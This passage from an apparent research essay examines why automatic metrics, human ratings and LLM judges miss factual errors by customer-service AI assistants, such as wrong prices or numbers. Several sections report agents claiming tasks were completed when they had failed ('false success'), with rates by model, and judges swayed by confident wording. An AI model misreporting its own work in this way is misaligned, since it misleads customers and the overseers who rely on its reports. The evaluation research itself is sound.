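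Averaging scores over many texts hides even more errors. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes a translation system that sometimes wrongly put Hindi digits into code, equations and web addresses. After its developers removed one misleading instruction, these errors fell from 1,012 to 607, but the mean score from their automatic MQM assessment rose only from 96.0 to 96.1.

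### Why a wrong number costs so little

Amrhein and Sennrich suspected that XLM-R, the pretrained network inside COMET, was part of the cause because it may give very similar vectors to different numbers. Later research shows that embeddings do represent quantities poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and two answers that differed only in the number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. On average, the right answer's vector was closer to the question's in 54% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Models built on large language models scored 56%, and older designs scored 51%. Accuracy was 62% for decimals such as 0.5 but no better than chance for four-digit whole numbers.

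Progress since then has been slight. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 models on lengths, weights, volumes and times. Two of the most downloaded models placed "2.5 meters" closer to "7.5 meters", which shares the ".5", than to "3 meters". The rank correlation between vector similarity and real distance averaged 0.36, where 1 would be perfect, and newer or larger models were not clearly better. Opitz and Michail also trained a simple model to reweight the vectors, in case they contained the information but the cosine gave it too little weight. The average correlation on held-out examples rose only from 0.33 to 0.36. *TabEmbed* (2026) is more hopeful. Its embedding model, trained specifically on tabular data, separated values above and below a threshold much better than a standard model did.

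These findings don't fully explain COMET's misses, because comparing quantities is harder than noticing that they differ. The embedding models that Kalogeros and colleagues tested ranked nearly all the number pairs correctly, and one of them, Jina Embeddings v3, has an architecture based on XLM-R. A sentence vector evidently contains some information about a number, even if it contains little about the number's size. COMET's low penalties must therefore come at least partly from its later training.

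COMET may have seen too few wrong numbers in training, because the translation systems that supplied its examples seldom made such errors. Amrhein and Sennrich tested this by retraining the direct-assessment model with about 61,000 synthetic examples added to the original 640,000 or so. In each synthetic example, they changed a number or a name and lowered the human score by a fixed amount. The retrained models penalised wrong numbers more, and the most heavily adjusted one chose fewer of them in the decoding experiment. But it still did worse than BLEU in both translation directions, and it remained much less sensitive to a single changed digit than to a misspelt noun.

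Researchers usually judge a metric by how well its scores correlate with human scores, but the retraining also showed that this check can easily miss this kind of change. The retrained models' correlations stayed within 0.006 of the original's on average, so a developer relying on correlation would have had no reason to prefer the models with larger penalties for wrong numbers.

The remaining possible cause is the human scores. If annotators overlooked a wrong year, or took off only a few points for it, COMET learned to do the same. Amrhein and Sennrich raise this possibility but leave it for later work. Their retraining gives it some support, because the size of the deduction made a large difference. Lowering the scores of the synthetic examples by 0.2 had only a slight effect, but lowering them by 0.8 made COMET more sensitive to several kinds of number and name error than to the same changes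 in nouns.

The COMET model trained on experts' error annotations chose more than twice as many wrong numbers as the one trained on overall ratings, even though experts who mark every error should be less likely to overlook a wrong number than people who give a single rating. The study does not explain this result. According to Zouhar and colleagues, most of the human scores available for training such metrics are still direct assessments. In a direct assessment, an annotator who spots a false date in an otherwise excellent translation has to account for both the error and the overall quality in one score between 0 and 100.

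## Human ratings and preferences

COMET was trained on human scores, but developers can also collect such scores directly by asking customers or paid raters to judge replies on a Likert scale or pick the better of two. A person knows that 24 rolls is half of 48, a difference that similarity scores don't capture, but a rater without the billing record cannot tell which number is right.

A wrong price reads as well as the right one, so raters who don't check it have no reason to mark it down. Their ratings therefore measure qualities such as tone, clarity and confidence, and how welcome the reply's news is.

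People can rate a false reply above a true one because it gives them better news. Jake Moffatt would probably have rated Air Canada's false answer about bereavement fares above the true one, which he would not have welcomed. The toilet paper customer might have marked the wrong reply down because it seemed to double the price, but would have marked a true announcement of the same increase down just as much.

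Raters can catch some factual errors, either because they know the shop's prices or because the error contradicts an earlier message. Testers can also give raters the facts, as Novikova and colleagues did with their restaurant and hotel descriptions.

### Ratings with and without the record

In the ninth Dialog System Technology Challenge, a competition for task-oriented assistants, crowd workers chatted with each entry to reach a set goal, such as booking a hotel, and then judged whether it had succeeded. They had no access to the database and could not check a price or a booking reference, so the organisers measured success both with and without a database check. The system in *AuGPT* (2021) had the best success rate by the workers' judgments alone, but not once the database check counted. Its developers counted 21 cases of invented values, by far its most common error.

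One of the joint winners gained a lot in the human evaluation by rewording its replies. In *A Hybrid Task-Oriented Dialog System with Domain and Task Adaptive Pretraining*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021) noticed that short confirmations left some users unsure they had the right train. They added rules to list the route, time and price in the confirmation, without changing the booking itself. Fuller confirmations help users spot mistakes, but an invented price would look as convincing as a correct one.

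*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to play users of various ages and backgrounds. Each simulated user asked an AI agent to do something on a replica of a real website, such as sending an email or booking a stay. The user judged the result from the agent's final message and open pages, then judged it again after seeing what had changed on the site. Of 800 failed tasks, the simulated users believed that 56% were done at first and 27% after seeing the changes.

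Part of that drop is misleading, because some users had asked the agent to stop at a draft, which the benchmark counts as a failure. Li and colleagues also analysed 205 failures in which the user had not asked for this. In 75 of them, the agent's final message misreported the outcome, and the simulated users rated these failures higher than the accurately reported ones (3.47 against 3.13 out of 5). They believed that 55% of the misreported tasks were done, against 41% of the others. After they saw the site, they believed that 33% of the misreported tasks were done. Simulated users are imperfect stand-ins for people, however, and two human annotators gave the same rating as the simulated user in fewer than 40% of cases.

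A rater asked for a preference instead of a rating sees the 24-roll and 48-roll replies side by side and will at least notice that they disagree. But without the billing record, the rater can only guess which is correct, and may simply choose the better deal.

Some studies also explicitly tell raters to ignore task success. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), for example, annotators compared 175 pairs of conversations and chose the system that the user would find more satisfying, using criteria that included helpfulness, tone and clarity. That is reasonable in a study of satisfaction, but such preferences are not designed to catch a failed booking. The two annotators for each pair agreed only 47.4% of the time, with ties allowed.

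### Averages and the bottom of the scale

A rater who has the record, spots the wrong price and gives the lowest score can lower an assistant's average only slightly. A Likert scale is ordinal, so its points have an order but no fixed distance between them. The step from 1 to 2 may matter far more to a rater than the step from 4 to 5, but an average treats them as equal.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, use economic theory to identify the assumptions behind averaging ratings. They treat each rating as an estimate of utility, the benefit a person gets from a text. They treat a system as a lottery over all the texts it might produce, so its average rating estimates the lottery's expected utility. The averages reflect a rater's preference between two systems only if the sizes of the differences between ratings are meaningful and the rater always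 prefers the system with the higher expected utility. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers treated Likert points as evenly spaced and only one justified doing so.

Average ratings can rank systems in the wrong order even when the points on the scale are evenly spaced, because raters have to round. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 5 and raters round up to the next whole number. One system's replies are all worth 4.0, so its average rating is 4. Half of another system's replies are worth 4.1, which rounds up to 5, and half are worth 3.1, which rounds up to 4. The second system's average rating is 4.5, although its replies are worth only 3.6 on average.

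The lowest score on a rating scale limits how much a serious error can reduce an assistant's average. On a five-point scale, an error can lower a reply's rating by at most four points, and raising four other replies from 4 to 5 offsets that. Suppose one assistant gives 1,000 correct but curt replies, and raters give each a 4. Another gives 990 charming replies that earn a 5 and 10 replies with a wrong price that earn a 1. The second assistant averages 4.96, and it would stay ahead of the first until a quarter of its replies were wrong.

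The assistant that raters prefer can be the worse choice once costs are counted. If customers value charm at 10 cents a reply and each wrong price leads a customer to order an unneeded $69.50 delivery, 990 charming replies add $99 in value, while ten wrong prices cost $695.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky discuss disastrous outputs through the independence axiom, one of the conditions that expected utility requires. If a rater prefers system X to system Y, mixing the same share of a third system Z into both should not change that preference:

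X ≽ Y exactly when pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z, for any p above 0 and up to 1

In their counterexample, Z sometimes produces offensive text. Both mixtures may then become unusable, in which case the company no longer cares which was better before. A wrong price can have the same effect, as when Who Gives A Crap shut down its agent after one publicised exchange.

In principle, an average could account for a disaster by giving it a sufficiently negative utility, but a rater cannot express that on a scale that stops at 1. Preferences have the same weakness, since the charming assistant in the example would win 99% of its comparisons with the curt one.

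Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose showing people several outputs from each system and asking how likely it is that one system is better. They tested this with 90 crowd workers, using stories written by people and by four versions of GPT-3. The new method recovered all five of the rankings they expected, while Likert ratings recovered only two. But the result still depends on which outputs the rater reads. The workers saw five stories from each source, and if an assistant misquotes a price in one reply out of 100, someone who reads five replies has about a 5% chance of seeing an error.

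Customers' ratings also tend to cluster at the top of the scale. In *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), customers gave 44% of about 3,600 conversations the highest score, 5. An expert reviewed 50 of these and rated 27 of them 4 or lower. A 4 does not mean the conversation failed, but customers give 5s so readily that the score does little to separate good conversations from bad ones.

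### Confident wording

Raters who have the means to check facts may still miss errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied this with language models that are now far out of date. The models summarised news, described products and answered how-to questions. One group of crowd workers rated 900 outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked each output for ten kinds of error, including false statements, repetition and refusals to answer.

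A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusals lowered it most, while false statements and misrepresentations of the user's request had much smaller effects. An assistant that declines to guess a price could therefore lose more points than one that guesses wrong.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make the models sound confident or cautious. Crowd workers again marked errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals.

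| Requested style | Outputs marked false by crowd workers | Outputs marked false by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Crowd workers reported errors at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in the confident style, but at more than half their rate in the cautious style. The researchers' figures are rough, because 300 outputs across five styles leave only about 60 for each, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. Still, among the three styles that did not vary the complexity of the language, the confident style was where crowd workers found the fewest errors and the researchers found the most. Outputs that seemed more assertive also tended to get higher overall quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68.

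Asking raters separately about accuracy does not fully solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some outputs that answered a different question. Answering the wrong question doesn't make an output less true, but crowd workers marked more factual errors in these outputs. Their general impression seems to have affected their judgement of the facts. Looking for errors also affected overall ratings, which tracked the errors more closely when people had to look for them first. A checklist should therefore help if raters can look up the answers, but they can't use Wikipedia to check details such as the number of rolls in someone's subscription.

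More recently, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argued in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that ratings may not express real preferences, because people often make up an answer on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. This filtering suits questions of value, but it would do less to catch a wrong price, because a rater can genuinely and consistently prefer a false reply.

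### Satisfied raters and failed tasks

Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, tested whether satisfaction is related to task success. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline and an AI agent handles the request. Success depends mainly on whether the database ends up in the right state, although a language model scores part of some retail tasks.

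The main experiment covered 25 agents, built on models from six providers, and about 3,700 conversations. A smaller experiment used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 12 configurations, four of which had severe restrictions, such as a limit of six steps per conversation. Three people rated 150 conversations on a scale from 1 to 7 without knowing which configuration produced them or whether the task succeeded. These conversations appear to come from the smaller experiment, since Bodhwani and colleagues report average human ratings for its 12 configurations.

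Raters gave 40 of the 150 conversations an average satisfaction score of at least 5. Of those 40, 23 (57.5%) had failed, compared with 86 (57.3%) of all 150. A satisfied rating therefore did not help predict whether the customer had got what they asked for. Ratings of clarity, respect, helpfulness and willingness to return were no better as predictors. The raters' satisfaction scores agreed closely with one another, so carelessness does not explain the result. The agent limited to six steps completed none of its tasks, yet its average rating of 4.64 was higher than those of all three configurations meant to be the best.

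In one conversation, a customer asked for changes to all their pending T-shirt orders. The agent reported that "Both modifications have been completed successfully", and the raters gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7. But one pending order had not changed, and nothing in the chat showed this. Facebook's support agent made the same kind of error when it made up a case number.

Bodhwani and colleagues also had language models score the conversations in two roles. As a shopper, the model saw only the visible chat and rated how the conversation felt. As a supervisor, it saw the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls, which are the agent's requests to the company's systems. The supervisor's instructions put company policy and solving the customer's problem first.

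| Rater | Conversations | Failed, among those rated satisfactory | Failed, among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 150 | 57.5% | 57.3% |
| Model as shopper | Same 150 | 59.5% | 57.3% |
| Model as supervisor | Same 150 | 47.6% | 57.3% |
| Model as shopper | 25 agents | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| Model as supervisor | 25 agents | 20.0% | 40.2% |

The supervisor did better on both sets, but by a much smaller margin on the 150 conversations that people had rated. Comparing the supervisor's 20.0% with the human raters' 57.5% would exaggerate its advantage, because the two figures come from different conversations. The two roles also received different evidence and instructions, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from seeing the tool calls.

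When averaged for each agent, the supervisor's scores produced almost the same ranking as the success rates, with a correlation of 0.94. But when two agents' success rates were less than 10 percentage points apart, the supervisor preferred the worse one in 31% of pairs, compared with about 1% of pairs that were further apart. Developers comparing two versions of an assistant often face differences this small. Some of the 31% may be due to noise in the success rates, which have standard errors of 3 to 6 points.

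The human result also has limits. It rests on only forty conversations, so by a standard calculation the true failure rate among satisfied ratings could be anywhere from about 42% to 71%. The customers were simulated, and the raters were bystanders with no money at stake. The raters were told to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", so it is less surprising that their ratings did not reflect the outcome.

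τ²-bench mostly counts wrong end states, such as an order left unchanged, rather than false statements. An agent that fails and admits it still counts as a failure, and Bodhwani and colleagues do not report how many failed conversations misled the customer. Their second data source, on mathematics tutoring, comes closer to measuring false statements. Twelve of 31 conversations that people had rated at least 8 out of 10 ended with a wrong answer. One tutor received a 10 after confirming a total of 165, when its own working implied 330.

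Other evidence is more favourable to ratings. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), a study of voice assistants, user satisfaction correlated at 0.87 with the share of task steps that the assistant completed. That figure appears to be based on averages for whole models, which can differ widely in ability. Even the model playing the shopper picked the worse agent in only about 10% of the pairs with clearly different success rates. Satisfaction probably falls when an assistant visibly struggles, but much less when a fluent assistant gets one number wrong.

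### Asking again later

Customers eventually notice many errors, for example when an unneeded delivery arrives or an airline refuses a refund. A rating collected then could reflect the loss.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied 200 people in a simulated shop. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to question a chatbot because the products' features were hidden. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the service again and chose whether to keep or return the product.

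Half of the participants used a chatbot trained on ratings given immediately after a conversation. The other half used one trained on ratings that took the simulated outcome of the purchase into account.

| Training | First rating | Later rating | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were nearly the same, with the one that misled people rated slightly higher. Their later ratings differed by more than a point. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a person's first rating and how well the purchase had served them.

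Delayed ratings worked well in this experiment because every buyer learned the truth, but real customers often don't. Someone who cancels a subscription because of the false 24 may never find out that the new quantity was 48. The experiment had a similar gap because people who bought nothing, including anyone put off by a false statement, received no further information and had no product to return.

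Companies could also count repeat contacts, in which a customer writes again about a matter the assistant had apparently settled. A second message about the same charge is a reason to compare the first reply with the billing record. But people also write again because a courier is late, and some customers leave without writing again. The count would therefore be a poor estimate of how often an assistant makes false statements, though it could help a company decide which conversations to check first. Neither repeat contacts nor delayed ratings can help before launch, when no customer has yet acted on a reply.

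## Language models as judges

An LLM judge can score thousands of test conversations before launch. Developers can also give it material that a paid rater would rarely have time to read, such as the log of every request the assistant sent to the company's systems. The errors the judge can catch depend largely on which material it receives.

### What a judge can read

Nearly every judge reads at least the assistant's final reply, and most read the whole conversation. Each additional kind of material a judge receives lets it check for more errors.

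| Material | Errors a judge can check with it |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Messages that contradict each other, sums that don't add up |
| Tool calls and their results | An action the assistant reported but never attempted, a price that differs from the one it looked up |
| Task | A change to the wrong order |
| Company policies | An invented rule, a promise the company doesn't allow |
| Database | A wrong statement about the customer's account, an action that left the wrong result |

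A judge that reads only the chat has no reason to object to the reply that promises 24 rolls, and might even score the correct reply lower for contradicting the company's email. Giving the judge the company's policies would not help, because they don't list what each customer has ordered. The agent's tool calls would help if the agent had looked up the subscription and received the number 48. If the agent had looked up nothing, the judge could detect that the claim had no source, but would still need the billing record to find the right number.

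A better model cannot make up for missing evidence. Mohammadi (2026) demonstrated this in *trajectory-judge* with a simulated support desk. Mohammadi made 300 faulty copies of correctly handled refund requests, each with one fault, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. In 200 of the copies, the final reply stayed the same. A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these, depending on the fault, but it flagged the correct originals just as often. The same model, given every step and told to check each one, flagged all 200 and none of the 100 correct runs in the test.

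### Tests with inserted errors

Doddapaneni and colleagues had already used pairs of this kind in 2024 to expose blind spots in judges of single replies, as Mohammadi notes. Pairs are useful because a raw detection rate flatters a judge that objects to everything. Subtracting the false alarms corrects for this:

discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

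Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, used this measure on AI agents that work with patient records. Although the setting is medical, the errors resemble those of a shop's assistant, and include a tenfold dose, a test result that differs from the record, and an order the agent reported but never placed. Six openly available models judged 416 runs with one inserted error each, along with the correct originals. The table shows their average discrimination in percentage points.

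| The judge reads | Error leaves final answer unchanged | Error changes final answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −1 | 0 | 54% |
| Also the tool calls | 46 | 16 | 39% |
| Also the record system's responses | 81 | 68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's written reasoning | 81 | 59 | 6% |

Errors that change the final answer are the most similar to the false 24. Judges that read only the task and answer could not detect them at all, because a wrong test result looks as plausible as a right one. Adding only the tool calls helped little, since they contain the agent's requests but not the returned values.

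Even judges with all the material had the most difficulty with misreported values. On average they flagged 49% of them, compared with 93% of dose errors and 80% of false reports that an order had gone through. A majority vote of the six judges flagged only 35% of misreported values. Ghafouri also read the explanations for 40 verdicts of "safe" and found that nine mentioned a contradiction between the reported value and the record, even though the judge had passed the run.

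The false alarms also matter more when errors are rare. If one run in 100 contained an error, only about a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct.

Judges without a record to check against have to rely on general knowledge from their training. In *ReFACT (2025)*, a benchmark of altered scientific texts, GPT-4o scored 60% when comparing texts to find the false one, against about 50% for guessing. It was also worse at locating a swapped name or term than an inserted negation. A swapped quantity in a customer's account should be harder to detect, because general knowledge doesn't include the correct figure.

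The judge's instructions matter too. When Mohammadi gave the model every step but asked only about the reply, its discrimination on the 200 hidden faults fell from 100 points to 69. But telling it to check each step did not make it check the reply reliably. Fifty of the faulty copies had one of four invented promises added to the reply, an error much like the rent extension in Raleigh. The judge had the full log and a written procedure that allowed only statements supported by the lookups. It flagged one of the promises every time, but the other three only once in 42 cases. The model had only 14 billion parameters, so a stronger one may well do better.

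A judge in commercial use can also miss an error because its scoring form has no place for it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their own company's agent, which takes food and drink orders. The judge scored whether the agent understood the customer, kept to the brand's voice and personalised the reply. Human reviewers found nine recurring problems in one batch of conversations, and the automatic checks had caught two of them. Wrong prices and totals usually got through because the judge did not compare them with the cart.

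In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge's free-text notes mentioned a suspected fault in 125. Most of the notes described trouble with the cart or the order confirmation, but the judge almost always recorded these as brand-voice faults. None of the conversations failed the release check, because it did not use the judge's scores.

Judges can do well when they have the right document and a narrow question. In *Automated Factual Benchmarking for In-Car Conversational Systems using Large Language Models*, Giebisch, Friedl and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the passages of a BMW manual that an in-car assistant had retrieved, and asked whether the assistant's answer matched them. GPT-4 agreed with experts on about 92% of 103 answers. That rate doesn't show how many wrong answers GPT-4 caught, because a judge that approved everything would also agree with experts on every correct answer. The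 check also depends on the retrieved text being correct, and in the toilet paper case that text could have been the email with the typo.

### False success

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, uses the term "false success" for cases where an assistant fails a task but says it is done. Facebook's agent did this when it reported an escalation that never happened.

Advani analysed 9,876 conversations from τ²-bench, the benchmark used in GAUGE, in which agents built on eight models served simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The benchmark's automatic check marked 1,730 of these conversations as failures. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message, using one text pattern to find claims of completion, such as "successfully" or "has been processed", and another to find admissions, such as "I cannot" or an offer to transfer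 the customer to a person. A failure counted as false success if the message contained only a claim, and as honest failure if it contained only an admission.

| Domain | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The telecom figure may be low because the simulated customer in those tasks can check the result independently. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because only one domain works that way and it produced just 15 false successes. The rate also varied between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking often inferred that an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

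GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini then served as judges. Each gave a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and its confidence in that verdict, which Advani converted into a failure score. The judges used five prompts. One simply presented the whole conversation, including the tool calls. Of the other four, one left out the closing message, one removed everything the agent had said, one supplied a checklist, and one asked for a turn-by-turn review.

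Advani measured the results by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If F is a randomly chosen false success, T a randomly chosen true success and s the judge's failure score, then:

AUROC = P(s(F) > s(T)) + ½ × P(s(F) = s(T))

The best combination of judge and prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, scored 0.640, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

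Three of the judges also received the benchmark's task specification, which includes the list of expected actions. Compared with the same prompt without the specification, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.576 to 0.632, the best of the three, and GPT-4o's from 0.488 to 0.529, but did not improve Llama's. Advani concludes that judges have the information but fail to use it. This is only partly right, because two of the judges did improve, though by much less than one would expect from a list of the correct actions.

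Part of the explanation is that the judges treated confident language as a sign of completion. All three judges Advani examined gave conversations with confident closing language completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher than those with an admission of failure, whatever the real outcome. Some gap is reasonable because an admission is good evidence of failure, but an assistant can also score higher by hiding a failure. When Advani had 50 honest closing messages rewritten as confident claims, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict in about a quarter of the cases tested. But the judges still rated honest failures below false successes when they could not read the closing message, so its wording cannot be the only cause.

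A simple classifier did better, reaching an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. It counted words and pairs of words, gave more weight to the rarer ones, and learned from labelled examples which of them went with false success. But it does not check whether a refund exists, and its AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. It is therefore better suited to choosing conversations for people to review than to passing or failing them.

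Advani's comparison of review workloads exaggerates the classifier's lead over the best judge. Advani reports that when people review the 10% of conversations with the highest scores, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the judge finds 13%. But the reported precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set and about 45% of the judge's. With that share, even a perfect judge could find only about 22% of the false successes by flagging 10% of conversations. AUROC does not depend on these shares, so the gap between the classifier's 0.83 and the judge's 0.64 is more trustworthy.

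The labels are another weakness, because a text pattern cannot show that the claimed action never took place. An agent that truthfully reports a refund but gets another part of the task wrong would count as a false success. People who checked 200 labels by hand agreed with 91.5% of them, but the sample excluded the fifth of failures that were ambiguous. The classifier may also have benefited from reading the same messages that determined its labels. Removing its 30 most important words and phrases hardly changed its score, which is reassuring, but Advani ran that check on a split where the same tasks could appear in both training and testing.

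A second benchmark, AppWorld, avoids the problem with labels. Agents carry out tasks in its simulated apps, and some agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. They recorded "success" in 75.8% of the failed runs that had such a record. The judges' best AUROC was 0.54, but this figure means little. Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task, then measured how well the judges separated false successes from honest failures. Both groups had failed, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5.

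### Why GAUGE's supervisor did better

In GAUGE, Bodhwani and colleagues also measured how well judges separated failed conversations from successful ones. The model playing a shopper scored 0.49, no better than chance, and the model playing a supervisor scored 0.73. The shopper rated only how the visible chat felt, while the supervisor read the tool calls and the customer's goal and had instructions to give a low score to an agent that skipped a required check, even if it was polite.

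The supervisor's 0.73 looks better than the 0.64 of Advani's best judge, but the evidence it could see probably isn't the main reason. Advani's judges also read tool calls, and some had the full task specification. The supervisor was a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, and scored conversations from 1 to 7 with company policy first, whereas Advani's judges decided only whether the task was complete.

The supervisor's test was also easier, because it covered every kind of failure, including those the agent admitted. In Advani's data, false successes made up about 46% of airline and retail failures. A judge with an AUROC of 0.64 on false successes and 0.80 on the other failures would score 0.73 overall (0.46 × 0.64 + 0.54 × 0.80). The supervisor may therefore have been no better than Advani's best judge at catching false successes.

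Even a well-informed judge can miss such a failure. In one conversation, the supervisor gave 7 out of 7 to an agent that claimed to have changed all of a customer's pending T-shirt orders but had missed one. Twelve of the agent's 13 tool calls were correct, so the log looked almost complete. To notice the missed order, a judge has to list the orders that needed changing and check that each one was changed.

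Adding more judges did not solve the problem either, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. When two agents had similar success rates, the average of four judges preferred the worse agent in 27 of 87 pairs, as often as the best single judge did.

### Checking the record with rules

A program can do some of this ticking off without a large language model. Khoury, Lin and Mishra (2026), in *SAGE*, describe a system that breaks the evaluation of each turn into small yes-or-no questions. It needs a specification of the workflow, such as the details a train booking requires, and the recorded state before and after the turn. From these it checks for four errors:

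- The assistant ignored a value the user gave.
- It asked for the wrong detail next.
- It confirmed before it had everything it needed.
- It recorded a value that the conversation does not support.

If a user asks for a train to Oxford and the assistant confirms one to Cambridge, SAGE finds that the destination in the record has changed to Cambridge and checks whether the conversation supports that value. Fixed rules handle the simplest checks. Others go to a small neural network that estimates how likely the conversation is to support a statement and how likely it is to contradict it. If the two probabilities differ by less than 0.20, the network abstains. A turn fails if SAGE detects any error in it. An undecided turn counts as acceptable.

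SAGE settled 81% to 91% of its questions this way, with no paid calls to a language model. Khoury and colleagues compared it with judges built on GPT-4.1 and the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini, on conversations with inserted errors from three public datasets. The scores are F1, which here combines the share of flagged turns that were faulty with the share of faulty turns that were flagged.

| Test set | SAGE | Best GPT-4.1 judge | Best GPT-4.1 mini judge |
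|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ, all four errors | 0.866 | 0.797 | 0.759 |
| MultiWOZ, unsupported values | 0.920 | 0.923 | 0.901 |
| Schema-Guided Dialogue | 0.864 | 0.789 | 0.859 |
| ABCD, unsupported values | 0.929 | 0.873 | 0.777 |

No judge was significantly better than SAGE on any set. SAGE's leads over the GPT-4.1 judges were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, except on Schema-Guided Dialogue. The tests also favour SAGE, because three of the four error types were inserted under the same conditions that its rules check for. For example, Khoury and colleagues inserted a premature confirmation by having the assistant confirm with a required detail missing, which is what the rule looks for. They acknowledge this and regard the unsupported values as the fairer test.

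When two people labelled 194 of the turns instead, SAGE's F1 was 0.825 and the best judge's was 0.904. Nearly all of the gap came from ignored values. The annotators could see the recorded state but called only one of 30 such turns a failure. Either they didn't compare the record with the request, or they didn't think the omission mattered. Without these turns, SAGE and the best judge were close, at 0.909 and 0.920.

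Language-model judges need the recorded state to catch some errors, but access to it did not reliably improve their performance. Access lowered one GPT-4.1 judge's F1 on unsupported values from 0.923 to 0.834, but raised a GPT-4.1 mini judge's F1 on Schema-Guided Dialogue from 0.789 to 0.859. Khoury and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 gave too much weight to whether the record was consistent and too little to whether the conversation supported it.

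SAGE as described would not catch the false 24 either. It checks the values an assistant writes into the record, and an assistant writes nothing when it answers a question about an existing subscription. A developer would have to add a rule that compares the new quantity in the reply with the one in the billing record.

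## How metrics are validated

Developers usually choose a metric because earlier tests found that its scores agree with people's. Researchers call this kind of test meta-evaluation. They compare the metric's scores with human scores either reply by reply or system by system, after averaging each system's scores. The result is usually a correlation or, for preferences, the share of comparisons in which the metric and people prefer the same option.

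A metric can do very well at both levels while ignoring severe errors completely.

### Why a metric that ignores errors can pass

Suppose the true value of a reply to a customer is:

v = q − c·e

Here q is the reply's ordinary quality, such as its clarity and tone, scaled to have a variance of 1, and e is 1 if the reply contains a severe error and 0 otherwise. Severe errors occur with probability p, independently of q, and each one lowers the reply's overall value by c standard deviations of ordinary quality. The metric's score is q, so it measures ordinary quality perfectly but is unaffected by severe errors.

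A correlation is the covariance of two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations. Because e is independent of q, the covariance of q and v equals the variance of q, which is 1. The variance of e is p(1 − p), so the variance of v is 1 + c²p(1 − p). The metric's correlation with true value is therefore:

corr(q, v) = 1/√(1 + c²p(1 − p))

| Cost of an error (c) | Errors in 0.1% of replies | Errors in 1% | Errors in 5% |
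|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 30 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

With human ratings, c is small because a short scale limits how far a rating can fall below the average. If ratings on a five-point scale average 4 with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest rating is only three standard deviations below the average. Even if raters catch every error and give each of those replies a 1, c is only about 3. If 1% of replies contain an error, the metric still has an excellent-looking correlation of 0.96 with those ratings.

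The real cost of an error can be far higher. If one standard deviation of ordinary quality is worth 70 cents to a customer, an unneeded $69.50 delivery of toilet paper costs about 100 times that, so c is about 100. The same metric's correlation with true value is then 0.10.

Real metrics measure ordinary quality imperfectly, which makes the problem even harder to notice. In this example, a metric that correlates at 0.50 with ordinary quality would correlate at 0.48 with the human scores, and few developers would investigate a gap of 0.02.

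The calculation penalizes every error equally and assumes that errors are unrelated to ordinary quality. In practice, a confused reply may be both badly written and wrong, so the metric gives it a low score for the bad writing. If replies with errors averaged one standard deviation lower in ordinary quality, the correlation at c = 100 would rise from 0.10 to 0.20. If they averaged one standard deviation higher, perhaps because the assistant sounds most confident when it guesses, the correlation would fall to almost zero. At c = 3 it would stay at 0.96 in both cases, so the human ratings would not distinguish them.

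### Averages over whole systems

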